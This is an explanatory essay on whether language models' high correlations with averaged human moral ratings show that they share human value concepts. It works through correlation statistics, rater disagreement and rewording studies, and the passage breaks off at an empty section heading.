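# Agreement with average human ratings as a test of shared value concepts

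## What is measured when a model is said to agree with human value judgments?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. That text is full of people praising, blaming, apologising and arguing about what is fair, and since about 2020 a growing number of researchers have tested how much models learn from this moral talk. Most often, they collect moral judgments from a group of people, give a model the same items, and compare the two sets of answers. On many of these tests, recent models' answers come very close to the average person's. This has encouraged the idea that the models have learned human value concepts such as fairness and decency, and that human values may be rather easy for a machine to learn.

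"Fair" is a contested value term, meaning that competent speakers apply it differently even when they agree on every fact of the case. Two people can read the same pay settlement and disagree about whether it is fair. A model can match the average of their ratings, but it takes some argument to show that the model has learned what "fair" means. Much of that argument depends on how researchers produce these numbers.

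### How opinions become a number

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rating task. Participants in the United States read one-sentence descriptions of behaviour, such as someone copying a classmate's answer sheet or giving his coat away in the cold, and rated each from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Other researchers ask for a yes or no and use the share of people who said yes. People can also rate single words this way, marking how good or bad "freedom" or "greed" sounds to them.

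The researchers then average all the ratings for an item and treat the result as "the human answer". With enough raters, averaging largely cancels out individual quirks, such as misreading a sentence or using only the ends of the scale. It also hides real differences of opinion. In Schröder and colleagues' data, always paying off one's debts before buying things for oneself and campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners got nearly the same average ratings, 2.56 and 2.60. But the standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the mean, was 1.46 for the debts and 2.19 for the prisoners. People disagreed considerably more about the campaign, and an analysis that uses only the averages misses this.

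To get a rating from a model, researchers give it much the same instructions they gave people, often add a few example scenarios with ratings (few-shot prompting), and ask for a number. A model's output is partly random, so Schröder and colleagues presented every item ten times and averaged the answers.

The wording of the request affects what a model's agreement with human ratings means. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their own moral ratings of 144 scenarios, but on an international survey of family values they asked for an estimate of the average response in the human sample. That estimate is a forecast of opinion, which a model can make without sharing the opinion, just as a pollster can forecast the vote for a party she detests. A model's "own" rating may well draw on the same knowledge of what people tend to say, so agreement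 alone does not show whether the model was giving its own judgment or predicting other people's.

For the comparison itself most of this work relies on Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r. Picture a chart with one dot per scenario, where the horizontal position is the human average and the vertical position is the model's rating. The coefficient measures how closely the dots keep to a straight line. With x for the human averages, y for the model's ratings, and a bar for the mean over all scenarios:

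r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For each scenario, the numerator multiplies the human rating's difference from the human mean by the model rating's difference from the model's mean. The product is positive when both ratings are above their means or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the sum of these products to between −1 (a perfect line sloping down) and 1 (a perfect line sloping up).

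The formula uses distances from each side's own mean and divides out the overall spread, so some errors do not affect the result. Suppose people average −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five scenarios and a model answers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The model's rating is two points too low for the worst act and two points too high for the best one, but r is exactly 1. It would also be 1 if the model rated everything one point too high. Such errors also occur in real data. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave the debts 3.70 and the prisoners 3.86, both more than a point above the human averages, yet its correlation with people was 0.99 across the set of thirty scenarios that included these two.

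A correlation of r = 0.95 means that a straight line through the model's ratings accounts for about 90% (the square of r) of the variation in the average human ratings from one scenario to the next. The calculation does not include variation from one person to the next. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that a model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones, which a reader could easily but wrongly take to mean that the model gave the human answer 95 times in 100.

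A rating places each item on a scale from bad to good. To compare whole sets of concepts, researchers use similarity judgments. They show people every possible pair from a list of words, such as "fair", "equal", "generous", "loyal" and "free", and ask how alike the two words are in meaning. The averaged answers form a table of how similar people consider each pair. A researcher can build the same table for a model by asking it for the same ratings, or by measuring distances between its embeddings, the lists of numbers in which it encodes words and sentences and which tend to lie near each other when the meanings are related. The correlation between the two tables shows how similarly people and the model organise the concepts. Agreement on similarity can differ from agreement on good-or-bad ratings. Two people may both rate "fair" and "equal" as very good while only one of them treats the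 two as nearly the same idea. Researchers call this difference representational misalignment.

### The 0.95 result and its forerunner

An early version of the test used the model's embeddings of questions instead of its answers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model trained mainly on books and the English Wikipedia. They put 54 verbs, from "murder" through "go" to "congratulate", into questions of the form "Should I …?" and recorded the embedding of each question. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the embeddings differed most. Bad acts lay towards one end and good acts towards the other, so they called it a moral direction. A new phrase's moral score is its position along this direction, scaled so that "kill people" scores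 −1.

29 volunteers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries answered 117 such questions with yes or no. Many of the questions tested whether context makes a difference. For example, BERT's score was 0.4 for "killing time" and −1.0 for killing people, and people's answers also differed between the two. Across all the questions, the correlation between BERT's scores and the share of yes answers was 0.78 for the volunteers and 0.79 for the online workers.

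The result depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues found only a moderate correlation or none when they picked verbs at random, so one could find the moral direction in BERT if one already had a fair idea of which acts were good and bad. They also wrote that they did not mean to show that such models "understand" morality. But in the same passage they concluded that putting human values into AI systems "may not be insurmountable in the long run", which goes far beyond a correlation of 0.79.

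Two years later, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, reported that moral ratings by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. People still quote that figure. The scenarios came from five published psychology papers and ranged from yelling at a server and stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. The prompt included 16 scenarios as examples, and the model rated 464 others. The team checked for leakage, meaning that the model had memorised the scenarios and their scores. They also noted that a graded scale can show that murder is worse than lying, whereas the yes-or-no scores in older work class both as immoral. Later retests have reproduced the correlation on the original scenarios but reached conflicting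 conclusions about what happens when the wording changes.

Dillion and colleagues also found that within each gender and age group, the correlation between the model's ratings and the group's average stayed above 0.93. This only weakly answers the worry about disagreement. The breakdown covers only one of the five sets of scenarios. It also still uses averages, and if the average ratings of women and men agree closely, a model that matches one will more or less automatically match the other. Age and gender are also not the obvious places to look for the sharpest moral disputes, and the article gives no breakdown by politics, religion or country.

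The team called their finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that a text states openly: an intentional act, the damage that follows, and a vulnerable victim who suffers it. A model that detects these features will get most scenarios roughly right. GPT-3.5 differed from people in cases where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team and GPT-3.5 did not, perhaps because the case sets loyalty against good sportsmanship. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, a case that sets the harm done against protecting one's comrades.

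They considered their most important caveat to be that a language model can act as only a single participant. It learns from the words of millions of people and then tends to collapse them into one "modal opinion", the most common answer, which can differ from the average. If 60% of people rate an act +3 and 40% rate it −3, the most common rating is +3 and the average is 0.6. On items where nearly everyone agrees, the two are close, so a model that has learned only the most common opinion will look like a model of the average.

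### What the critics replied

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied the same summer in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They accepted the correlation but denied that it lets a model stand in for people. Suppose a researcher gives the model a new scenario for which no human data exist, and the rating is surprising. Perhaps some people really would judge that way, or perhaps the model has responded to an irrelevant detail or the case is too unlike its training text. Only new data from people can settle which. The model is therefore least trustworthy in the cases where it would be most informative. Harding and colleagues accepted that a model's answer could slightly shift a researcher's expectations, which is all that Dillion's team had recommended, but they noted that many sources can do that without counting as experimental data. They added that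 a model reflects average opinion over some past period, while opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s.

One of their supporting points now looks weaker. They argued that models, being so good with text, would not help identify which test items confuse people, but Dillion and colleagues report in the 2026 follow-up that models can track people's own ratings of how confusing a scenario is. The argument about surprising answers still holds, because researchers can learn that a model tracks human confusion only by asking humans.

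The dispute was about whether psychologists could do without human participants, but Harding's argument also applies to value concepts. Having a concept includes being able to apply it to new cases, and a high correlation on a fixed list of scenarios is evidence about new cases only to the extent that they resemble those on the list.

Tests of this design are nevertheless the most common in the field. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Two date from 2020 and 34 from 2024, and the survey puts the doubling time at about 14 months. All but one of the 69 test the model's verdicts on cases, and 52 (75%) score those verdicts against a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 papers check whether a model judges similar cases consistently, 13 look at steerability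 (whether one can direct a model towards a given moral outlook, for example through the prompt), and 10 ask whether a verdict is at least reasonable, regardless of the reference answer. The scenarios are mostly short, fixed and written so that the morally relevant facts stand out. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar think such scenarios do 99% of the work for the model and test it only on the remaining 1%.

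Their deeper objection is to the reference standard. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so individual judgments don't provide a correct answer until someone aggregates them. Different ways of aggregating give different results, some of them incoherent. Here is a small example in the spirit of a theorem they cite by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. Three people agree that Ann did wrong if, and only if, she promised to come and then stayed away. One thinks she promised and stayed away. Another thinks she promised and came. A third thinks she stayed away but never promised. The majority view is then that Ann promised, that she stayed away, and that she did nothing wrong, which is inconsistent even though each person's views are consistent. Taking the mean of a numerical scale avoids this problem but can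 produce a rating that nobody gave. If half the raters choose −4 and half choose +4, the mean is 0, or "morally neutral".

Human ratings can still be useful as a standard. Snoswell and colleagues allow for extreme cases, and when nearly every rater condemns an act, a model that approves of it is wrong however the ratings are aggregated. The objection becomes stronger as raters disagree more.

### From a matched average to learned values

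"Agreement" between two people, or between people and a model, can mean a shared verdict, a shared concept or shared motivation. A shared verdict is the same answer on the same case. A shared concept is a common way of sorting and relating cases, including new ones. Two colleagues who disagree about whether a bonus was fair may both think that effort, need and prior promises bear on the answer and that the recipient's height does not. They share much of the concept of fairness even though they reach different verdicts. A student who has memorised last year's answer sheet shares the examiner's verdicts on those questions and perhaps nothing else. Shared motivation means that the judgment guides what one does. A good swindler knows what his victims regard as honest, but that knowledge does not make him act honestly. Snoswell and colleagues make this last distinction, between understanding moral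 reasons and acting on them, and hold that current models are far better at understanding them.

The tests described so far measure verdicts. To get from there to a conclusion about human values takes a chain of steps, which people seldom write out in full:

1. The model's ratings match the averaged human ratings.
2. The averaged rating expresses a concept that people share.
3. So the model has that concept.
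4. So human values are easy to learn, perhaps so easy that any capable learner would find them (the hope that goes by the name of natural abstraction).

Disagreement among people leaves the first step alone. However much they quarrel, their ratings have a mean, and a model can match it.

The third step would have problems even if everybody agreed. A model might match the ratings by detecting intention, damage and victims, as Dillion's team suggested. It is unclear whether this counts as a shortcut, because Kurt Gray, a psychologist on that team, has long argued that people's own moral judgments rest on much the same features. If he is right, a model that detects those features has a good part of the concept. The cases of the coaches and the soldiers suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked another part, which is how people judge when the features conflict. The fourth step generalizes from one program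 trained on human writing to learners in general. If "learning values" includes acting on them, the learner must also be motivated to do so, which no rating task measures.

Disagreement among raters threatens the second step, and if that step fails, so do the third and fourth. Raters can give different marks for different reasons. They may hold the same view but mark it carelessly, in which case the average is the best available estimate of what they all think. They may share a concept but weigh its parts differently, so that the average is a compromise between their verdicts. Or they may mean different things by the word, in which case the average mixes answers to different questions. The averages look the same in all three cases, and so does the correlation computed from them.

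In Schramowski's table, for example, the students in Darmstadt split evenly on whether one should eat meat, for a score of 0.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The online workers mostly said yes and scored 0.8. BERT scored −0.6, which can fairly be called a miss by either group's standard. But the two human groups are further apart than BERT and the students are, and pooling their answers would give a score that describes neither group.

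## What can a high correlation with the average hide?

The question about eating meat was one of 117, so BERT's error on it hardly affected its overall correlation with people's ratings. The same can happen with a whole group of disputed questions. For example, a hypothetical test could have 100 scenarios that people rate from −3 (very wrong) to +3 (very good). Everyone gives −3 to 50 of them and +3 to another 40. On each of the last ten, half the people answer −3 and half answer +3, so the average is 0.

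Three models agree with everyone on the 90 clear scenarios and differ only on the ten disputed ones:

| Model's answer on the ten disputed scenarios | Correlation with the averages | People who gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| +3 on all ten | 0.95 | half |
| −3 on all ten | 0.95 | half |
| 0 on all ten | 1.00 | nobody |

These correlations come from Pearson's formula. The human averages have a mean of −0.3 over all the scenarios, and their squared differences from that mean add up to 801. For the model that answers +3, the ratings have a mean of 0, their squared differences from it add up to 900, and the products of the human and model differences add up to 810. So r = 810/√(801 × 900) = 0.954. For the model that answers −3, r = 792/√(801 × 864) = 0.952. The model that answers 0 has ratings identical to the human averages, so r = 1.

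Two models that contradict each other on every disputed question therefore get the same score, and the top score goes to a model whose answers to those questions nobody shares. The correlation depends on how the averages vary from scenario to scenario, and the disputed scenarios add almost nothing to that variation. Each has an average of 0, only 0.3 from the mean, so the ten together contribute 0.9 of the total squared deviation of 801, or about 0.1%. If a model answered each of the ten by coin toss, all 1,024 possible sets of answers would give a correlation between 0.948 and 0.954.

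The example is extreme, but some real sets of scenarios are much like it. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, a psychology study of emotions, used 20 scenarios that the researchers expected people to call immoral and 20 they expected people to call moral. On a scale from −3 to +3, the immoral ones averaged −2.00 and the moral ones 1.90. The thirty original scenarios that Schröder and colleagues took from the GPT-3.5 study divide even more cleanly, since sixteen have average human ratings of 2.40 or higher and the other fourteen have averages of −1.96 or lower.

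On those thirty scenarios, a program that could only label acts "good" or "bad", and labeled every one correctly, would correlate at 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was also 0.99. So on this set a model can get a nearly perfect score just by telling obviously good acts from obviously bad ones. The thirty were selected from the 464 scenarios in the GPT-3.5 study, and the same may not hold for the full set.

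### What an average near the middle means

In the invented test, an average of 0 came from people who felt strongly and disagreed, but it could also have come from people who were all indifferent. If everyone rates crossing an empty road as 0, a model that answers 0 matches the human view exactly.

The standard deviation helps distinguish the two situations. On a scale from −4 to +4, it is 0 if everyone chooses 0, and 4 if half the raters choose each end. If people picked one of the nine ratings at random, it would be about 2.6. Schröder and colleagues also wrote a second version of each scenario, and several of those have averages very close to 0. One, about a politician who used federal tax dollars to build an extension on his city, averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 2.64, about the same spread as random picks. Another, about someone shielding their money from falling debris during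 an earthquake, averaged exactly 0 with a standard deviation of 2.01. A reader who saw only the averages would think people considered both acts morally neutral, but many of the raters clearly didn't.

Even the standard deviation doesn't show how the ratings are distributed. If half the raters choose −2 and half choose +2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. Both figures are the same if the raters spread themselves evenly over the seven ratings from −3 to +3. The first pattern suggests two camps, while the second looks more like general uncertainty, or a sentence that people read in many ways (which may well be the trouble with the politician's city). Researchers have to look at the full distribution of ratings to tell these patterns apart.

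Researchers can also remove the neutral option from the scale. The disgust study had no 0 option, so its raters had to choose a side. An average of 0 on such a scale can only come from raters on opposite sides. The drawback is that people who are indifferent have to report a slight preference they don't have.

### How far apart two groups can be

The 100 scenarios were chosen to make a point, so it is worth asking what a correlation of 0.95 allows in general. Suppose that the raters belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and that each rating is the sum of three parts:

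- S, a part that both groups share;
- D, a group part, which members of A add and members of B subtract;
- noise, meaning slips and quirks of the individual rater.

S and D vary from scenario to scenario, with variances s and d. We assume they are uncorrelated, so how good or bad people jointly find an act doesn't help predict which group likes it better. With many raters the noise averages out, so group A's average rating is S + D and group B's is S − D. Since the groups are equally large, D cancels and the overall average is S.

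Now take a model that answers exactly as group A does, S + D. Its covariance with the overall average is s, its own variance is s + d, and the variance of the overall average is s. Its correlation with the overall average is therefore

r = s / √[(s + d) · s] = √[s / (s + d)], so that r² = s / (s + d).

The correlation between the two groups follows in the same way. The covariance of S + D with S − D is s − d, and each group's average has variance s + d, which gives

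correlation between A and B = (s − d) / (s + d) = 2s / (s + d) − 1 = 2r² − 1.

If r = 0.95, the two halves of the population correlate with each other at 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.80. A model that always matches one half's ratings can therefore correlate at 0.95 with the average human rating. At r = 0.90 the correlation between the halves is 0.62, and at r = 0.71 it is about 0.

A correlation of 0.80 between groups may reflect broad agreement, with small differences on every question. But the groups could also agree completely on most questions and take opposite sides on the rest, as in the invented test, where the two camps correlate at 0.82 and contradict each other on ten of 100 scenarios. Disputes about value often follow this second pattern, with a few questions on which people won't change their position.

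The figure of 0.80 also assumes that the model's answers fully follow one group's. If the model instead answers S + ½D, halfway between the overall average and that group, a correlation of 0.95 with the average is compatible with groups that correlate at only 0.40. A model that answers exactly S will score 1.00 even if the groups disagree about almost everything. So the correlation with the average doesn't limit how divided people could be unless we also know where the model's answers fall between the groups'. If the averages contain noise or the model makes errors of its own, these account for part of the shortfall from 1, so a model that otherwise follows one group and has r = 0.95 implies groups that correlate somewhat above 0.80.

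Two of the formula's assumptions matter. The first is that the groups are the same size. If they aren't, the overall average leans towards the larger one. For example, if the groups correlate at 0.80 and make up 70% and 30% of the raters, a model that answers as the majority does will correlate at 0.98 with the overall average, and one that answers as the minority does will still reach 0.90. The second assumption is that D does not rise and fall with S, and the formula fails when it does. This could happen if group A felt more strongly than group B about the same things, condemning bad acts more and praising good ones more. The groups' averages would then correlate perfectly even though their ratings differed.

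### Why an average is easier to match than a person

A model cannot predict the slips and quirks of an individual rater and would gain nothing from doing so. Averages contain much less of this noise, and a formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the amount. Suppose that the ratings of any two people correlate, typically, at ρ. If a researcher averages k people, and then averages another k people, the two averages will correlate at

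R = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Suppose the variance of one person's ratings is 1, with a portion ρ shared by all raters and the remaining 1 − ρ specific to that person. Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the shared portion unchanged and divides the specific portion by k. R is the shared portion's fraction of the resulting variance, ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula above. Each added rater raises R by less than the one before. If ρ is 0.4, R is 0.57 for panels of two people, 0.87 for panels of ten and 0.95 for panels of thirty.

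By the same reasoning, a model can correlate more strongly with a crowd's average than with the crowd's individual members. If ρ is 0.4, a model that reproduced the common portion perfectly would correlate at 1.00 with the average of a very large crowd but at √0.4, or about 0.63, with a typical member. A model that correlated at 0.95 with the average would correlate at about 0.60 with a typical member. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports such a gap in a study where ChatGPT and 63 people rated the attractiveness of 40 faces. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the average rating and at about 0.36 with individual raters.

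If the averages contain noise, no model can be expected to reach a correlation of 1.00. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a model could reach, given how much the raters differ. For the average of ten raters with ρ at 0.4, it is the square root of 0.87, or 0.93. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the raters randomly in half and correlating the two halves' averages. If the halves correlate at 0.90, the Spearman–Brown formula (with k = 2 and ρ = 0.90) gives 0.95 for the full panel, and the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.97. A model that scores 0.97 has done as well as can be measured with these data, and a model that scores clearly higher has probably had access to the ratings.

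Neither the formula nor the ceiling distinguishes noise from conviction, which is a serious gap for contested value terms. The portion 1 − ρ includes every difference between raters, whether it comes from ticking the wrong box or from a long-held opposition to abortion. In the invented test, two randomly chosen raters correlate at about 0.91 on average, because half the pairs come from the same camp and half from opposite camps. Panels of ten therefore correlate at 0.99, which is extremely reliable by the usual standard. But as the panels grow, the average for the ten disputed scenarios converges on 0, an answer that no rater gave.

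### How many people it takes to beat a model

Dillion's team suggested in their GPT-3.5 study that a language model's answers might "indirectly capture millions of human minds". Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, proposed checking such claims with the "number needed to beat", which is the number of people whose ratings a researcher must average to come closer to the accepted human averages than the model does.

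The test used the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and four published collections of ratings of English words. Trott gave GPT-4 much the same instructions as the original raters. He then recruited new American participants, showed them the same words, and dropped those who failed an attention check or whose ratings barely correlated with the published averages. He drew random panels from the rest, of increasing size starting with one person, averaged each panel's ratings, and correlated them with the published averages. The main results use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the items, not on the distances between them.

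| What people rated | GPT-4's correlation with the published averages | Average correlation for one person | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb") | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete or abstract a word is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How iconic a word is, meaning how far its form resembles its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

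Trott concluded that GPT-4 reflected the judgment of more than one person on these tasks, but that the crowd was "not particularly large". Compared with people, GPT-4 did best at rating words as positive or negative, the task closest to value judgment. On that task, its ratings were closer to the published averages than those of about 80% of the participants.

The figure of 11 is uncertain, though. The 142 participants remaining for that task were spread over 17 word lists, about eight to a list, so only the lists with the most participants could supply a panel of 11. The type of correlation also mattered. With Pearson's r, no human panel of any available size beat GPT-4 on positive and negative words, while on the relatedness of word uses GPT-4 did no better than a typical individual.

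None of the four tasks involved moral scenarios, and on most of them the average is what one wants, since few people have a stake in how abstract the word "bow" is. Trott warned that an average may not be a coherent thing to measure when the raters come from distinct populations, and that "which humans" a model represents matters as much as how many. The invented test supports his warning. Every rater in it correlates at about 0.95 with the averages, and so does a model that takes one side in all ten disputes. The model that answers 0 on the disputed scenarios correlates at 1.00. By Trott's measure it would match an infinitely large crowd, even though it agrees with no rater on those scenarios.

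### Right order, wrong distance

A correlation does not change when all of a model's ratings are shifted or stretched, so a model can rank acts much as people do and still be far from their average ratings on most of them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* by the university's Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues. They compared predictions by two OpenAI models, the older text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

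The two models also used few distinct scores for the 60 situations. One used nine and the other 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. As a result, the models gave identical ratings to situations that people saw as very different.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing a single respondent with an average. A respondent has to pick one of a few numbers on the scale, while the average of 940 people can fall almost anywhere between them. Averages also tend to be less extreme than individual ratings. If most raters give an act −4 and a few give it −1, the mean may be around −3, and a model that answers −4 will look too harsh even though it agrees with the majority. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Schröder's thirty original scenarios follow this pattern. They were further from the midpoint than the human averages on 29 of the scenarios, and by about 0.9 points on average across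 all thirty. This is an error if the model was meant to predict the average, but if it was giving its own ratings, they may be no more extreme than an ordinary participant's.

Stretched ratings can matter a lot in practice because people often use ratings to make decisions. With the human averages for those thirty scenarios, a filter that blocks every act rated below −3 would block four: a politician building onto his home with tax money, children left for two hours in a hot car, a baby shaken until it nearly died, and a false rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, it would block all fourteen of the bad acts, including closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour, even though the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.99. Reporting the average absolute difference between the model's ratings and people's alongside the correlation would reveal the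 problem.

### Changing a word and the meaning with it

The second versions of the scenarios were the main part of the study by Schröder and colleagues. They suspected that models do well on published scenarios because the sentences resemble text in the training data, and that similar wording affects a model's rating more than similar meaning does. So they greatly changed the meaning of each of the thirty scenarios by changing a word or two, sometimes a single letter. A man who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him".

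They recruited 400 Americans online, removed those who failed an attention check, and had the remaining 374 rate either the original or the reworded scenarios. Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They told both the people and the models in the instructions that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

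| Model | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points between the two versions in a pair, far more than any model's. People rated shaming the elder −2.94 on average and shaving him 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. People's average rating of campaigning for the release of prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35 when "wrongfully convicted" became "rightfully convicted", while GPT-4o-mini's rating went from 3.86 to 3.81. The human average crossed the midpoint in eight of the thirty pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's rating crossed it in none.

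Noise can't explain the lower correlations, even though people's ratings of the new sentences varied more. Each version had nearly 190 raters, enough to make the averages very stable, and a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the noise ceiling for the reworded scenarios at about 0.99. But some of the fall would have happened even if the models had understood every change of wording, because the test also became harder in another way. The original scenarios form two widely separated clusters, so sorting good from bad is enough for a correlation of 0.99. The averages for the new ones lie between −1.87 and 3.01, many of them near the middle, so a model has to get finer differences right. Bunched averages still can't explain a model's rating of −3.28 for closing the lift door on "an elderly mosquito", an act that people mildly approved of.

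Llama and Centaur came closer to people than the two OpenAI models did. Their ratings changed more with the wording, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, the correlation between each model's ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly from the human correlation. But their ratings changed on different items than people's did. When Schröder's team used a fitted line to predict the new ratings from the old, separate lines for people and for each model fitted significantly better than a shared one. Centaur's extra training on human responses made almost no difference.

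The study shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on the original scenarios and still make these mistakes when the scenarios are reworded. The original correlation could not distinguish a model that understood why shaming an old man is wrong from one that reacted to a sentence about cutting off his beard. The study does not show that current models would make the same mistakes, since all four models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, or build on one that does. Many of the new sentences are also too strange to come up in ordinary moral life.

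### What the average is good for

Averaging can still be useful. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) retells the classic example in its favour, Francis Galton's study of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Galton recorded 787 guesses. The middle half spanned 74 pounds, yet the median was only 9 pounds out, an error of less than 1%, because some people guessed too high and others too low, and their errors largely cancelled.

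Moral ratings contain errors too, and comparing a model with a single careless participant would teach a researcher little about either. The case for averages is strong for ratings of words, where most of the differences between people really are noise, and models can help estimate those averages. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide for researchers, calls models' estimates of word properties useful but imperfect. Trott found that adding GPT-4's ratings to those of a small human panel usually brought the panel closer to the published averages.

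Averaging has limits even where a true answer exists. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites recent analyses of professional forecasting in which the crowd's simple average was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. The researchers behind those analyses suspect that striking successes, like the crowd's estimate of the ox's weight, have made crowds seem more accurate than they are. Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If everyone at the fair had overestimated the ox by 50 pounds, the average would have been 50 pounds too high.

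If moral questions have right answers that people see imperfectly, the average human rating should be nearer the truth than most individual ratings, provided that people's moral errors are largely independent. Often they aren't, because people pick up prejudices from their neighbours. A prejudice that most raters share will bias the average almost as much as it biases their own ratings, however many raters there are. For someone who thinks that people on both sides of a dispute may be judging reasonably, there is no single true value to estimate, and the midpoint between the two sides has no special claim to be correct.

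The better defence is that a high correlation rules out many bad models. If a model that matched the averages in the invented test perfectly were changed to reverse its answers on one in ten of the clear cases, approving of five acts everyone condemns and condemning four that everyone praises, its correlation would fall from 1.00 to 0.80. A model that rated acts at random would score around 0, and so would one that rated them by sentence length, unless length happened to correlate with goodness. Ruling out such models is useful because most of what people expect of each other day to day is uncontroversial, and a model that approved of shaking babies would be unfit for almost any use, whatever its views on the disputed cases.

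A correlation of 0.95 can still hide serious errors. If the otherwise perfect model reverses two of the clear cases, approving of one act that everyone condemns and condemning one that everyone praises, its correlation is 0.955. The model that matches half the population in all ten disputes scores almost the same, 0.954, although the first model's errors are much more serious. Listing the scenarios where each model's ratings are furthest from the human average makes the difference clear.

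## Do people who disagree about a value word share its concept?

Suppose a town council charges every household £200 a year to pay for a flood wall. A researcher asks two residents how fair the charge is, on a scale from −4 to +4. Ruth answers −2 and Colin answers +2, so a model that answers 0 matches their average. But what the model has matched depends on why Ruth and Colin disagree. They may believe different things about the charge, weigh the same considerations differently, or mean different things by "fair".

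### Three ways to dispute a tax

In the simplest case, people who disagree share a standard but have different information. Suppose Ruth and Colin both think a tax is fair only if it spares people who can't afford it. Ruth rates the council's tax as unfair because she believes every household has to pay it, while Colin rates it as fair because he has read the small print and knows that the poorest are exempt. If Ruth read the small print, she would change her rating. The average of their ratings combines one standard with two different beliefs about the tax. Asking more people won't correct the average if a rumour has convinced half the town that there is no exemption, so it would be better to mention the exemption in the question.

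Now suppose that both know all the facts and there is no exemption. The charge treats every household alike, which both count in its favour. It also takes a bigger share of a small income than of a large one, which both count against it. They differ only in how much each point matters. Let e be a tax's score for equal treatment, a its score for respecting people's ability to pay, and w the weight a person gives to ability to pay. The person's rating is

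rating = w·a + (1 − w)·e.

Suppose the flat charge scores +4 for equal treatment and −4 for ability to pay. Ruth gives ability to pay a weight (w) of 0.75, so her rating is −3 + 1 = −2. Colin gives it a weight of 0.25, so his rating is −1 + 3 = +2.

In this version, the mean rating from any number of raters is w̄·a + (1 − w̄)·e, where w̄ is their mean weight. This is exactly the rating that someone with the average weight would give. There may be no such person, but her ratings would be consistent and would match the average for every tax. A model that weighed the two considerations equally could fairly be credited with the concept that Ruth and Colin share and a moderate way of applying it. This depends on the ratings being weighted sums. If Ruth thinks that any tax that leaves someone short of food is unfair, whatever its other merits, her ratings no longer fit the formula, and the averages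 may not fit any consistent set of weights.

In the third version, Colin calls a tax fair if the council adopted it by the rules and collects it as written. Ruth calls a tax fair if the burden matches people's means. They agree that the council followed the rules and that the charge is hardest on the poor. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes testing such cases by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Ruth and Colin would not, at least about the charge itself. The average of their ratings therefore mixes answers to two different questions. That average would rise if more people who use the word as Colin does moved to the town, even if nobody changed their mind about the charge.

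Ruth and Colin share a concept in the first two versions but not in the third, if sharing a concept means having a common way of sorting and relating cases, as defined so far. To tell the versions apart, the researcher would have to give them both the facts and see whether they then agree, collect their ratings of many other taxes to estimate the weights each of them uses, and ask them to make their point without the word "fair". Real disputes probably mix all three.

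### Equal ratings with different ideas behind them

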